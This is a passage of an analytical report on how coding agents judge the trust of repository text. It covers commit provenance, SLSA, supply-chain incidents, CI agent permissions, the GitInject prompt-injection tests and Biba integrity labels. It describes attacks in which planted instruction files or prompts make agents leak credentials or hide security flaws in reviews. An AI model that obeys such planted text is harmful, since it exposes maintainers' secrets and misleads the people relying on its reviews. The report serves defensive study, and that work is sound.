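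| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, 253 actions | 81.0% | 31.9% of those the classifier judged |

The 81.0% is partly due to edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier and made up more than a third of the actions. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did judge. Ji and colleagues say this reflects a very different workload and doesn't contradict the 17%. The test dates from April 2026, before some improvements, so the current version may do better. The test still suggests that the classifier is least reliable when the user hasn't clearly said what is allowed. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own data, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

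The classifier seems to catch dangerous commands better than an ordinary user does. In the test with paid testers, it blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

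Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and advises against using it to replace careful review of important infrastructure. But in the planted-command test, few people reviewed actions that carefully, and fewer did so as a session went on.

There is less evidence about hostile text. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with permission checks turned off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance, and the classifier had very few otherwise successful attacks to block.

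Shared repositories also expose two gaps in the design. First, auto mode allows edits to ordinary source files without a classifier check, and the harm in Bouras and colleagues' forged-login scenario is such an edit. Second, the classifier can check the command that starts the date-parsing tests, but it doesn't receive the contents of test files that the agent has read. It would probably allow the command, for the same reason that the developer would.

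Developers can also pass on hostile instructions themselves. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told the agent to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request offers little protection here, because the request contained the instruction.

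## Can a file's origin or author show that an agent may trust it?

Developers and classifiers both judge a request mainly by the action it names, so they do badly when a harmful action looks like part of the job. A harness could instead try to find out where the text behind the request came from. Browsers do something similar with a page's origin, but repositories have no agreed equivalent. Plausible candidates are the project's hosting address, the organisation that owns it, the commit hash, the file's directory, and the text's author. The date-parsing library is a fair test of all five because 38 people wrote it and the developer knows hardly any of them.

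### One address, many writers

Under the browser's exact rule, all projects on GitHub would share one origin, just as the students do in Barth's university example, so the address that identifies an origin has to include the names of the owner and the project. A developer who connects securely to that address can be fairly sure of getting the files GitHub holds for that project.

The owner didn't write all of them, though. Once a maintainer merged the outside contributor's edit to the instruction file, it had the same address as the founder's lines. The copied-in library has authors who may never have heard of the date-parsing project. If each of the 38 authors independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being malicious or losing control of their account, there would be a 3.7% chance that this was true of at least one of them. The maintainers should catch some bad changes before merging them,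 but the address doesn't show how well they do this.

A project can also include another repository as a submodule. Git stores the other repository's address and the commit to use, then fetches the files into an ordinary-looking folder. If the library kept its time-zone data this way, an agent could read text from both repositories without noticing that it came from different places.

Generated files are harder to classify by origin or author. For example, a script might build a table of time zones from a public database, and a bot commit the result every month. Anyone who edits the database can influence the text, and the project may let the bot skip review because reading the table is tedious. SLSA, a specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, warns that an attacker who takes over such a bot can submit a malicious change unseen. It recommends that two people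 review even a bot's changes.

GitHub's *Forks* explains that a project and all its forks form a network that shares Git data, so a commit someone pushes to their own fork may also be accessible through the original project's address, even after they delete the fork. In *Why did a branch in a fork show up in the original*, a post on GitHub's community forum, a maintainer known as egil asked how another person's branch had turned up in the project and whether a security setting was too loose. The reply explained that GitHub uses shared storage so that it needs only one copy of a commit that exists in both the project and the fork.

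GitHub chooses to show a fork's commits under the original project's address, and Git doesn't require this. *Accessing Fork Commits via Original Repository* describes a test with a commit that existed only in a fork. Under the original project's address, the hosting service Codeberg returned a "not found" page, while GitHub showed the commit with a warning that it didn't belong to any of the project's branches.

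Cloning the date-parsing library doesn't normally bring in these stray commits, because a clone copies only the project's own branches and tags. An agent is more likely to reach one by following a link, for example in a bug report. The link would contain the right owner and project name even though no maintainer had accepted the commit. A program that fetched only the text might never receive GitHub's warning.

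An agent could base trust more broadly on the organisation that owns a project, since a company or foundation has a reputation to protect and decides who may merge changes. But its projects may still contain outsiders' text, and control can pass to someone else. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, from an older version of the specification, describes a popular extension whose author sells the rights to a new owner, who then changes the code to mine bitcoin secretly at the users' expense. A tool that had stored the extension's name as trusted would keep trusting it after the sale.

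### Names can move, hashes can't

A commit's hash is computed from its files, its message, the names recorded in it and the hashes of the commits before it. Changing any of these produces a different commit with a different hash. For practical purposes, then, a hash identifies one exact snapshot, and nobody can make it point to another.

A commit's hash doesn't identify who accepted the snapshot, and an attacker's commit has a valid hash too. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the current specification about how projects manage source code, notes that the same commit identifier may appear in several repositories.

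People usually refer to commits by branch or tag name. A branch name moves forward with each new commit, while a tag is supposed to mark one release permanently. But anyone with enough access can move a tag, so the same version number can later refer to different code.

In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 repositories used on GitHub's build servers to list the files a change affected. The attacker obtained a token, a kind of password for programs, belonging to a bot that could change the project, then moved most of the version tags to a single malicious commit. Builds that requested a version they had used for months received code that copied passwords and keys from the build server's memory into the build log. Anyone could read the logs of public projects.

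The malicious commit was not on any of the project's branches. Its author field falsely named Renovate, a bot that many projects use for routine updates, so the name looked plausible. Checking the hosting address, organisation or version number would also have revealed nothing wrong. The commit's hash was different, however, so projects that had specified an earlier hash kept getting the old code unless they updated during the attack.

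Of the five, a hash is therefore best at detecting change, but it saves the developer the least work because every pull brings a new snapshot that the developer must judge on some other basis.

### Directories and download labels

A file's directory is the easiest indication of origin for a tool to use because it needs no outside information. The developer chooses where to put the project, but its contributors choose the layout inside. A rule that gave less authority to a copied-in library's folder would be useful because that text has an identifiable outside source. However, the rule would miss a paragraph copied from that library into the project's own README.

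GitHub also lets a project require approval from particular people before anyone changes files in a given directory. An agent that knew about this rule could infer more from a file's location in that directory, but the path would look the same without the rule.

Operating systems label downloaded files, but cloning a repository generally leaves its files unlabelled. The security company Red Canary points out that if Git did label every file it pulled, people would struggle to tell which ones needed special handling.

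If someone instead downloads the project as a ZIP file through a browser, the browser normally labels the ZIP. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* (2020), Apple's Archive Utility then copies the label to every file inside.

So a colleague who unpacks the date-parsing library from a ZIP may have a quarantine label on all 400 files, while the developer who cloned the same snapshot has none. The colleague's labels wouldn't show whether the founder or a stranger wrote the text. On a Mac, they might not show that a file was downloaded either, since The Eclectic Light Company found that sandboxed apps also add quarantine labels to documents that never came from the internet.

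### What Git records about an author

Each commit lists an author, who supposedly wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. Git takes both names and email addresses from settings on the committer's computer and doesn't check them, so anyone can make a commit in the name of a library's founder. Under SLSA, the hosting service records which logged-in account submitted the commit, since the service can check that itself.

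The author field can also mislead even when everyone is honest. If the date-parsing developer asks an agent to improve the instruction file and then commits the result, Git will normally record the developer as its author. The same happens when someone pastes in a paragraph from a website.

A signature is stronger evidence of who made a commit. The committer signs with a private key, and the signature covers the whole commit, including the names in it. A valid signature shows that someone used that key to sign exactly this content. Someone still has to establish whose key it is, which GitHub does by letting people register keys with their accounts. A thief with the key can also produce valid signatures, and the key's owner can sign text they haven't read.

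Merging can also remove the contributor's signature from the line of history that people look at:

- With an ordinary merge on GitHub's website, the contributor's signed commits stay in the history. GitHub adds a new commit that joins them to the main branch and signs it with GitHub's own key.
- With a squash merge, GitHub combines the contributor's commits into a single new one. The old signatures don't match the new commit, so GitHub signs it with its own key instead.

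GitHub correctly marks the squashed commit as "Verified", because GitHub created it. But if a harness loaded instruction files only when their latest commit had a verified signature, the outside contributor's edit would pass after a squash merge, even if the contributor had never signed anything.

Git's line-by-line history, called blame, shows the last commit that changed each line of a file, but that commit's author may not have written the content. If a maintainer re-indents the whole instruction file, blame will list the maintainer for every line, including the stranger's. It will also list a contributor as the author of a line in the founder's build instructions if the contributor only corrected a comma there. Git can try to follow moved text and can ignore commits that a project lists as reformatting, but these features rely on matching similar text and on someone keeping the list up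 to date.

Blame also leaves out deleted lines, which an agent can still read in the project's history. SLSA describes a pull request in which one commit adds something malicious and the next removes it. A reviewer who looks only at the combined change sees no malicious lines. Anthropic reports that a Claude model once searched Git history for the answers to a coding test, so agents may read more than the current files.

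| Candidate | What it identifies | Who controls it | Where it fails for the date-parsing library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting address | The project GitHub serves under that name | GitHub and the project's owner | It covers 38 authors and a copied-in library, and can lead to commits found only in forks |
| Owning organisation | The party that decides who may merge | The organisation's administrators | Outsiders write some of the text, and the owner can change |
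| Commit hash | One exact snapshot and its history | Nobody, once the commit exists | It changes with every commit and doesn't show who accepted the snapshot |
| Directory | A place on disk | The developer outside the project, its contributors inside | One pull can replace everything in it |
| Author | A typed name or, with a signature, a key | Whoever makes the commit or holds the key | Anyone can type a name, and squashing or reformatting can hide the original author |

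These signals are more useful together. Before loading a changed instruction file, a tool could show the developer the new paragraph, the account that submitted it and the maintainer who merged it. An edit by someone with no previous contributions would then stand out, though the developer would still have to read the paragraph.

### Sent, written, reviewed, safe

Readers can easily infer more from a green "Verified" mark next to a commit than it proves. They tend to confuse four claims, and the outside contributor's edit to the instruction file shows how much those claims differ.

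GitHub can support the claim that a particular account sent a file, because the contributor had to log in. The claim fails only if GitHub makes a mistake or someone steals a login or token, as happened with tj-actions.

GitHub cannot observe whether a contributor wrote the text they submitted. They may have copied it or had an agent write it. Authorship may not matter much here, because someone who means no harm can still pass on harmful text.

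GitHub can record that another account approved a change, but not how carefully the reviewer read it. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites an experiment in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, and reviewers caught most but not all of the flaws. Those reviewers were looking for bad code, whereas someone checking an instruction file may look only for spelling mistakes and outdated advice, and could easily approve a sentence telling readers to run a setup script first.

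Whether a file's advice to run a script is safe depends on what the reader will do with it. A person might open the script before running it, or ignore the advice. An agent with permission to run commands might follow it straight away. So a reviewer who approves the advice for human readers hasn't really judged whether it is safe for an agent.

The backdoor in XZ Utils shows that an account can have a lot of evidence in its favor and still make a malicious change. XZ Utils is free compression software included in most Linux systems. An account called Jia Tan began sending improvements in 2021. Other accounts complained about slow progress and urged the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Many people who have studied the case suspect that these accounts were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. By 2023, Jia Tan could merge changes and publish releases.

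In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular key run commands through SSH. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that SSH logins were slow and used too much processor time. He reported it on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted either release.

The changes came from the account that appeared to send them, and Jia Tan signed the releases with their own key. Any rule based on a contributor's record would have accepted Jia Tan, who had done more than two years of useful work. Part of the hostile code was inside binary files presented as test data, one of them made to look like a damaged archive, so a reviewer could hardly have spotted it by reading. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the Git repository.

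An attack on a coding agent might need less disguise than the xz attack, where the attacker had to hide a working program from people who read code. A malicious line in an instruction file can be plainly visible and still look like ordinary project advice.

### What can SLSA's source levels attest?

SLSA is meant to replace some of this guesswork with evidence. The hosting service issues attestations, which are signed statements about how a commit got onto a branch. It has four levels for source code, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

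| Level | What the project and its host must do | What this could show about the instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use version control | Which exact snapshot the developer has |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record how each new snapshot came about | Which account changed the file, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own technical rules on chosen branches | That the change met those rules, such as passing tests |
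| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | That two such people accepted the final wording |

This would help with several of the problems above. From level 2, the host has to attribute changes to authenticated accounts, which deals with forged author names. It also has to stop people moving protected tags, which might well have blocked the tj-actions attack. At level 4, an outsider's signature isn't enough. The contributor to the date-parsing library isn't a trusted person in SLSA's sense, so two maintainers would have to approve the edit, and approve it again if the contributor later changed it.

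SLSA's guarantees begin when a project adopts the controls and don't cover earlier commits. The date-parsing library could reach level 4 tomorrow even if its instruction file contained a five-year-old paragraph that nobody had reviewed. Many small projects may not reach level 4 because it requires two trusted people and they have only one maintainer.

Approval also applies to only one repository and branch. Even if the copied-in library's own maintainers reviewed it carefully, the date-parsing maintainers still have to review it when they bring it in. But SLSA lets a project permanently exempt trusted bots from review, and one of its examples is a bot that moves code from one repository to another. Copied-in text could then arrive without a second review.

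Exempting documentation from review is riskier when a project uses coding agents. SLSA describes a project that requires two reviewers for everything except files ending in .md, the usual ending for documentation. An attacker submits a harmful program named help.md, avoids review, and later persuades someone to run it. With a coding agent, the attacker wouldn't need to disguise a program, because the files it reads for instructions, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and most READMEs, already end in .md. SLSA advises projects to remove such exemptions. Projects that keep them should at least require review for their instruction files.

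SLSA acknowledges that it doesn't address a reviewer who approves without looking, a reviewer fooled by an attacker, or two trusted people who collude to add something harmful. It uses approval by two people as a stand-in for the organisation's intent, which is hard to define. If the producer is malicious, SLSA's controls can't directly help. Users then need some other basis for trust, such as an active community or the producer's legal and reputational incentives, and SLSA calls this "a judgement call with no straightforward answer."

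Anthropic argues that older checks such as fixing versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code protect against hostile code but miss prompt injection. In its example, a connector that lets an agent read from GitHub can pass malware checks and still load a poisoned README into the agent's context. This seems right for versions and signatures, but it is too strong for review. A maintainer who reads an instruction file and considers what an agent would do with it has a reasonable chance of noticing a bad instruction. SLSA requires reviewers to consider the security of the code, and extending that requirement to text that agents obey would be a small change.

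### The case for trusting familiar projects

VS Code's documentation says that developers who trust a project's authors and maintainers can trust its folder, and that repositories from well-known GitHub organisations such as Microsoft and Docker are usually safe. It suggests keeping each organisation's repositories in a separate folder, and the developer's own forks in another.

Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of two million popular repositories and found hidden attacks in four, or one in 500,000. If a tool wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless READMEs, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real hidden attack, and developers would soon learn to ignore it. The search didn't cover visible attacks or instruction files, but even if the true rate were 100 times higher, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each attack.

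Well-known projects also have more people watching them. Freund found the xz backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, and outsiders noticed the tj-actions attack within about a day. A malicious change to an obscure library might go unnoticed for much longer.

But popularity also makes a project more attractive to attack, as both cases show, and one successful change reaches far more people. VS Code's advice is also specifically about whether to let a project's code run. A developer who already relies on Microsoft's software takes little extra risk by building one of Microsoft's projects. That reliance is a poor reason for an agent to obey a stranger's bug report about the same project, or a comment in a library that Microsoft copied from someone else.

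The advice also doesn't settle the date-parsing case, because the library's 38 authors don't work for a famous organisation. The developer could reasonably decide to clone the library after checking how long the project has existed, how many others use it and whether its maintainers review changes. But that evidence is much too general to show that the agent should choose its next command based on last week's edit to the instruction file.

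### When a stranger's text comes from the user

A system can also lose track of a text's origin after reading it. Anthropic gives the example of a main agent that sends a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower job, to read untrusted material and report back. This can be safer if the sub-agent returns only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the report more than the original because its own sub-agent wrote it, it will also put more trust in any hostile instruction the report repeats.

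Pasting can also turn a file's text into part of the user's message. Suppose the date-parsing developer copies the README's setup steps into a request and asks the agent to follow them. If the agent had found those steps by opening the README, Claude Code's auto mode would have withheld them from its classifier. Once the developer pastes them, the classifier sees them as part of the user's message, which it uses to decide what the user has allowed.

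Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which an employee ran a prompt emailed by a researcher, was an extreme case. A check on the sender would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the employee's own session. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. In its view, the only defence that works here is to restrict the environment, by blocking the upload whatever the reason and keeping the credentials where the agent can't reach them.

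Afterwards, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to alert them if an agent picked up the prompt.

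## How is trust decided when an agent runs with nobody to ask?

Many coding agents now run on build servers, where they start automatically and finish before anyone looks. In these headless runs, no developer is present to look up who wrote a file before answering a prompt, so someone has to settle every question of trust in advance.

### Agents on a build server

Continuous integration means automatically building and testing a project whenever someone changes it or proposes a change. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. A project's workflow files list the events that start a job and the steps to run. When someone opens a pull request, for example, GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, which copies the repository and runs the steps. For the date-parsing library, those steps traditionally ran the tests and reported whether they passed.

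An agent can now be one of those steps. A maintainer might ask it in a comment to fix a bug, or the workflow might start it on every new issue or pull request. Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern common to several vendors' products, in which the workflow puts text from the issue or pull request into the model's prompt, then acts on the model's output.

The runner usually holds a token for the repository and an API key for the model. According to Microsoft, it may also hold cloud credentials and package publishing tokens. If the date-parsing library's runner held a publishing token, anyone who stole it could release a malicious version of the library to its users.

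A trust dialog can't help here because nobody is there to answer it, and a job that waited for an answer would stall. This is also why Adversa AI's TrustFall attack needs no keypress on a build server. Whoever writes the workflow file in effect decides the trust question for all later runs, including runs on pull requests that don't exist yet.

### Who may start the agent?

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (previously called Copilot coding agent) and OpenAI's Codex GitHub Action require the person who triggers a run to have write access, which is permission to change the project's files. If a stranger mentions @claude in a bug report about the date-parsing library, the agent won't start.

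Anthropic's action also rejects bots unless the maintainers list them, which prevents bots from triggering the agent in a loop. But *Security*, a page in the action's documentation, warns that the action doesn't check a listed bot's access to the repository. If a public project allows all bots, an outsider could create one and use it to start the agent with any prompt they choose.

Maintainers can also let people without write access start the Claude action. The security page marks this setting as risky and recommends it only for narrow jobs such as labelling issues. GitHub has a similar opt-in for Copilot automations, which start the cloud agent on a schedule or when an event occurs. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that they ignore events from people without write access by default and aren't available in public repositories.

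Some projects write their own check into the workflow. OpenWrt, which makes an operating system for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that starts a review only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for one in a comment.

These checks can fail. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* reports a flaw in the Claude action's permission check that let attackers submit text the action treated as trusted. In the worst case, an attacker could have added malicious code to the action's own repository and so reached the projects that use the action.

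Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes another flaw, in version 1.0.185. Adding a label to an issue can start the action, which checks the access of the person who triggered it and ignores comments posted after the trigger. These two controls are meant to stop anyone from adding text to a run after the check, but they relied on different events, so someone with GitHub's triage role, who can sort issues but not change code, could get text into the run.

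### Whose comments reach the agent?

Copilot cloud agent never receives comments from people without write access, according to GitHub. The Claude action can apply a similar limit, but maintainers have to list the people whose comments it should include. Otherwise it appears to include everyone's comments.

Leaving out strangers' comments loses useful information, because the person who reported a bug often knows the most about it. If a user of the date-parsing library comments that the failure occurs only in one time zone, Copilot won't receive that detail unless a maintainer repeats it.

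Both products also remove some hidden text, such as HTML comments. Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around its filter. Neither filter removes visible instructions, and a limit on comments doesn't cover the files in a pull request.

### Which branch supplies the configuration?

A pull request asks to merge a head branch, which contains the contributor's version, into a base branch, usually the project's protected main branch. An agent has to read the head branch to review it, but it doesn't have to take its own configuration from there.

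Before version 1.0.74, the Claude action started any MCP servers named in the contributor's branch, according to the security company Rapid7. An outsider could open a pull request and, once a trusted user or an automatic trigger started the action on it, run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. The action now first restores its MCP configuration and settings folder from the base branch.

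Anthropic also offers a simpler component, claude-code-base-action, which neither restores the configuration nor checks who started the run. The security page advises maintainers who use the more privileged triggers to put the base branch in the main working folder and any of the contributor's files the agent needs in a subfolder.

GitHub made the opposite choice for Copilot code review, a separate product from the cloud agent. Since July 2026, Copilot code review has read AGENTS.md, other instruction files and skills from the head branch, so that people can test changes to them before merging. The firewall that GitHub (2026) announced at the same time may limit data theft, but it can't stop a contributor's AGENTS.md from influencing the review of their own pull request.

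GitHub is stricter about a file that runs programs to prepare the cloud agent's machine. That file has no effect unless it is on the default branch, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*.

OpenAI's sample workflow takes the code and the review prompt from a trial merge of the pull request into its target branch, so a pull request that edits the prompt file would change the instructions for its own review. Under the default access check, a contributor with write access could start that review alone, but an outsider couldn't.

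### What may the run's token do?

GitHub restricts runs triggered by outsiders' pull requests. The Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* explains that the ordinary pull request trigger gives a run from a fork a read-only token and no secrets. Other triggers give the run secrets and a token with write access.

Without secrets, the agent has no key to call the model. Anthropic notes that on public repositories, its example review workflow therefore runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository. So by default, pull requests from forks, which come from the people the maintainers know least, get no automatic review. To have the agent review them, the maintainers have to start it themselves or use a more privileged trigger.

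The products also limit what the agent can do once it is running:

- **Claude Code GitHub Action** gets a short-lived token that works in one repository and can change files, issues and pull requests. By default, when someone mentions @claude, it puts its changes on a new branch and leaves a person to open the pull request.
- **Copilot cloud agent** can push to only one branch, has limited internet access, and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either.
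- **Codex GitHub Action** removes administrator rights on the runner before Codex starts. OpenAI warns that its read-only mode isn't enough to protect secrets.

Copilot's changes also don't trigger the project's other workflows until someone with write access approves them, since those workflows may have access to secrets. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators turn off this requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*) because waiting for approval delays the test results.

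Splitting the work between two jobs can limit the token's permissions further. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the job that ran Codex could only read the repository, and a second job posted its review. OpenAI's example from May 2026 keeps the second job but lets the first one write to pull requests. The older arrangement looks safer for a project that only wants reviews.

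### A maintainer starts an agent on a stranger's pull request

Suppose a stranger forks the date-parsing library and opens a pull request that fixes a leap-year bug. The pull request changes three files, including the instruction file. A busy maintainer comments, "@claude please review this."

The access check passes because the maintainer has write access, but it doesn't cover the stranger, who wrote nearly everything the agent is about to review. The maintainer could limit which comments the agent receives, but the agent would still have to read the stranger's code.

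The next safeguard is to load the agent's instruction file from the base branch, so that the stranger's version is only text under review. If the agent loads the file from the head branch instead, the stranger's edits become instructions for the review. The base branch isn't entirely safe either, because earlier maintainers may have merged a bad instruction without noticing it.

If hostile text influences the agent, the token's permissions limit the damage. An agent that can only read files and post a comment can't push malicious code, but it can still tell the maintainer that a dangerous change looks fine. An agent that can push may produce a commit whose signature and co-author line name only the agent and the maintainer, even if the hostile text shaped it.

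### What GitInject found

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on real GitHub workflows. The paper's tool creates a temporary repository, submits a contribution with planted text, lets the agent run, and checks the result. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the figures below are from a later revision.

Isbarov and colleagues tried 11 attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline in which the agent starts automatically on outside contributions. The attacker could open pull requests and post comments but couldn't push to the main branch or read secrets. Some attacks were meant to steal credentials, and others to make a reviewer miss a security flaw. The researchers ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times.

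The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out the Cline results and an attack that only increased the project's bill.

| Model | Text in pull requests and issues | Instruction file in the contributor's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
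| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Across the nine models, 4 of 30 attacks placed in the text of pull requests and issues worked, compared with 14 of 18 placed in instruction files. With all three Gemini models, an instruction to reveal Gemini's model key failed every time in a pull request's description but worked every time in the instruction file, so the wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. The harness had loaded the instruction file as guidance from the project's owner, and the model had no information showing that a stranger wrote it.

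In one test, a pull request contained a deliberate security flaw and an instruction file that discouraged the reviewer from reporting it. Claude missed the flaw when the file was present but reported it when the file was absent. This attack is hard to block because the agent only leaves something out of its review, without running a suspicious command or changing anything.

Both instruction-file attacks failed against the newest Claude and GPT models in the test but worked on the newest Gemini model. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to show a trend, and all three companies may have changed their products since the researchers reported the flaws.

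The sample of runs is also small. On GitHub, each combination either worked all five times or failed all five. Five failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with a rate as low as 56.6%. Ten reworded versions of two attacks gave the same results on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the findings probably don't depend on exact phrasing.

Two of the Claude attacks also worked through instruction files on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, succeeding in all five runs on each platform. On Hugging Face, the credential theft also worked through the pull request's description, perhaps because the agent there gave the description the same authority as the instruction file.

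It is less clear how often an outsider could start these runs without help. Under Anthropic's documented defaults, a pull request from a stranger's fork wouldn't start the Claude action. Isbarov and colleagues changed Gemini's trigger so that such runs would have secrets, but they list the Claude and Codex triggers as unchanged and don't explain there how those runs would get a model key. The results are therefore better evidence of what can happen after a run starts than of how easily a stranger can start one. They still apply to the date-parsing example, because the maintainer started that run. Isbarov and colleagues likewise note that approving a run by hand restores the exposure they studied.

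The platform's rules can stop an attack that otherwise works. One attack moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but it failed from an outsider's fork because the workflow never started.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

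| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token in the working copy | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove .md files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only listed groups of authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
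| Token, tool and .md measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

GitHub's standard step for copying a repository leaves the run's token where the agent can read it, but changing one line prevents this. The change had no downside in the tests, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects without an agent.

Restricting tools blocked the credential thefts that used shell commands, but an agent without a shell can't run tests to see whether a fix works, such as date-parsing tests for a leap-year fix. Restricting tools also doesn't help against misleading reviews.

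The author filter stopped every attack, but the score of 4 out of 5 understates its drawback for a project that wants help with outside contributions. If the date-parsing library got ten pull requests a month from strangers, the filter would stop the agent from reviewing any of them. A maintainer could let the agent review them by approving each run by hand, but that would add ten decisions a month, and each approved run would lose the filter's protection.

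Removing .md files lets the agent review all ten, but the agent then can't check changes to the documentation or follow the project's conventions. The list of files to remove can also go out of date. For example, Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another file type, and Isbarov and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could use those.

Loading the configuration from the base branch would probably suit the date-parsing maintainers better. If one of the ten pull requests edited the instruction file, the agent would still review it under the old instructions, and its reviews of the other nine wouldn't change. The maintainers would be unable to test new instructions in a pull request, which is the convenience that led GitHub to choose the head branch. Isbarov and colleagues didn't measure this option separately, and it wouldn't stop hostile text in the code or the description.

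All nine attacks still worked when the agent could advise but not merge, because it could leak a credential or write a misleading review. This restriction leaves the merge to a maintainer, which helps only if they read the stranger's three files as carefully as they would have without the agent's review.

A model costs money to run even when it refuses every instruction. In the attack meant to run up the project's bill, an oversized pull request cost the owner about $1.11 when Claude complied and $0.32 when it refused. Of the defences tested, only the author filter prevented that charge, because it stopped the model from running.

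## Can an agent's permissions depend on where the text it has read came from?

Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent was the only single defence that stopped every attack in the GitInject tests, but it also stopped the agent from helping with outside contributions. A less restrictive rule would let the agent read an outsider's text and then withdraw the permissions that an attacker could misuse through it. Computer security researchers worked out rules of this kind in the 1970s.

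### Biba's low-water mark

Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, described several ways to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. His model gives every program and file an integrity level. Under his strict rule, a program can't read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. This rule would protect a coding agent, but it would also prevent the agent from opening a stranger's test file.

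Biba's low-water-mark rule allows the read and lowers the reader's level afterwards. The new level is the lower of the reader's own level and the source's. If an agent starts at level *L*₀ and reads sources with levels *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, its level becomes

*L* = min(*L*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

An action that requires level *r* can go ahead only if *r* ≤ *L*, and *L* can't rise again during the session. In *APPA* (2026), which applies labels of this kind to agents, each tool result that the agent accepts also either lowers the agent's label or leaves it unchanged.

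For the date-parsing library, three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent has read | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Only the developer's request | Install packages, use the network and push commits, plus everything below |
| 2 | Files that a maintainer reviewed | Edit source files and run the tests, plus everything below |
| 1 | Text from outside the project, or text nobody reviewed | Read more files and describe a fix to the developer |

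Assume that the harness somehow has the right label for every file. A session could then go as follows:

1. The developer asks the agent to fix the failing test. The agent is at level 3.
2. The harness loads the instruction file, which a maintainer has reviewed. The level falls to min(3, 2) = 2.
3. The agent opens the failing test and the parser's source code. Maintainers reviewed both, so the level stays at 2.
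4. The agent runs the test. The output includes a warning from the copied-in library, whose authors are outside the project. The level falls to min(2, 1) = 1.
5. The agent works out the fix and tries to edit the source file. Editing requires level 2, so the harness refuses.

The agent lost level 3 before its first action and level 2 before its first edit. The refusal was reasonable, since the warning could have contained an instruction like the one in the forged-login scenario. But most sessions would go much the same way, and having the harness ask the developer each time would bring back the prompts that people approve without reading.

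Skipping the test output wouldn't keep the agent at level 2 for long. Suppose 40 of the 400 files belong to the copied-in library. An agent that opened 10 files at random would have about a 34% chance of avoiding all 40, and one that opened 20 would have about a 12% chance. Real agents don't pick files at random, but they do search whole folders, and one search result from the library would be enough to move the agent off level 2.

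### Why labels on whole files are too coarse

A file's label has to be as low as that of the least trusted text in it. Even if the founder wrote nearly all of the instruction file, a single line merged without review puts the whole file at level 1, and the agent starts every session at that level.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that gives more detail than a number by listing everyone who could have written a piece of data. When a program combines two pieces of data, it also combines their lists. After the agent had read a few of the library's files, its list might include most of the 38 authors. Someone would still have to decide which lists are acceptable for which actions.

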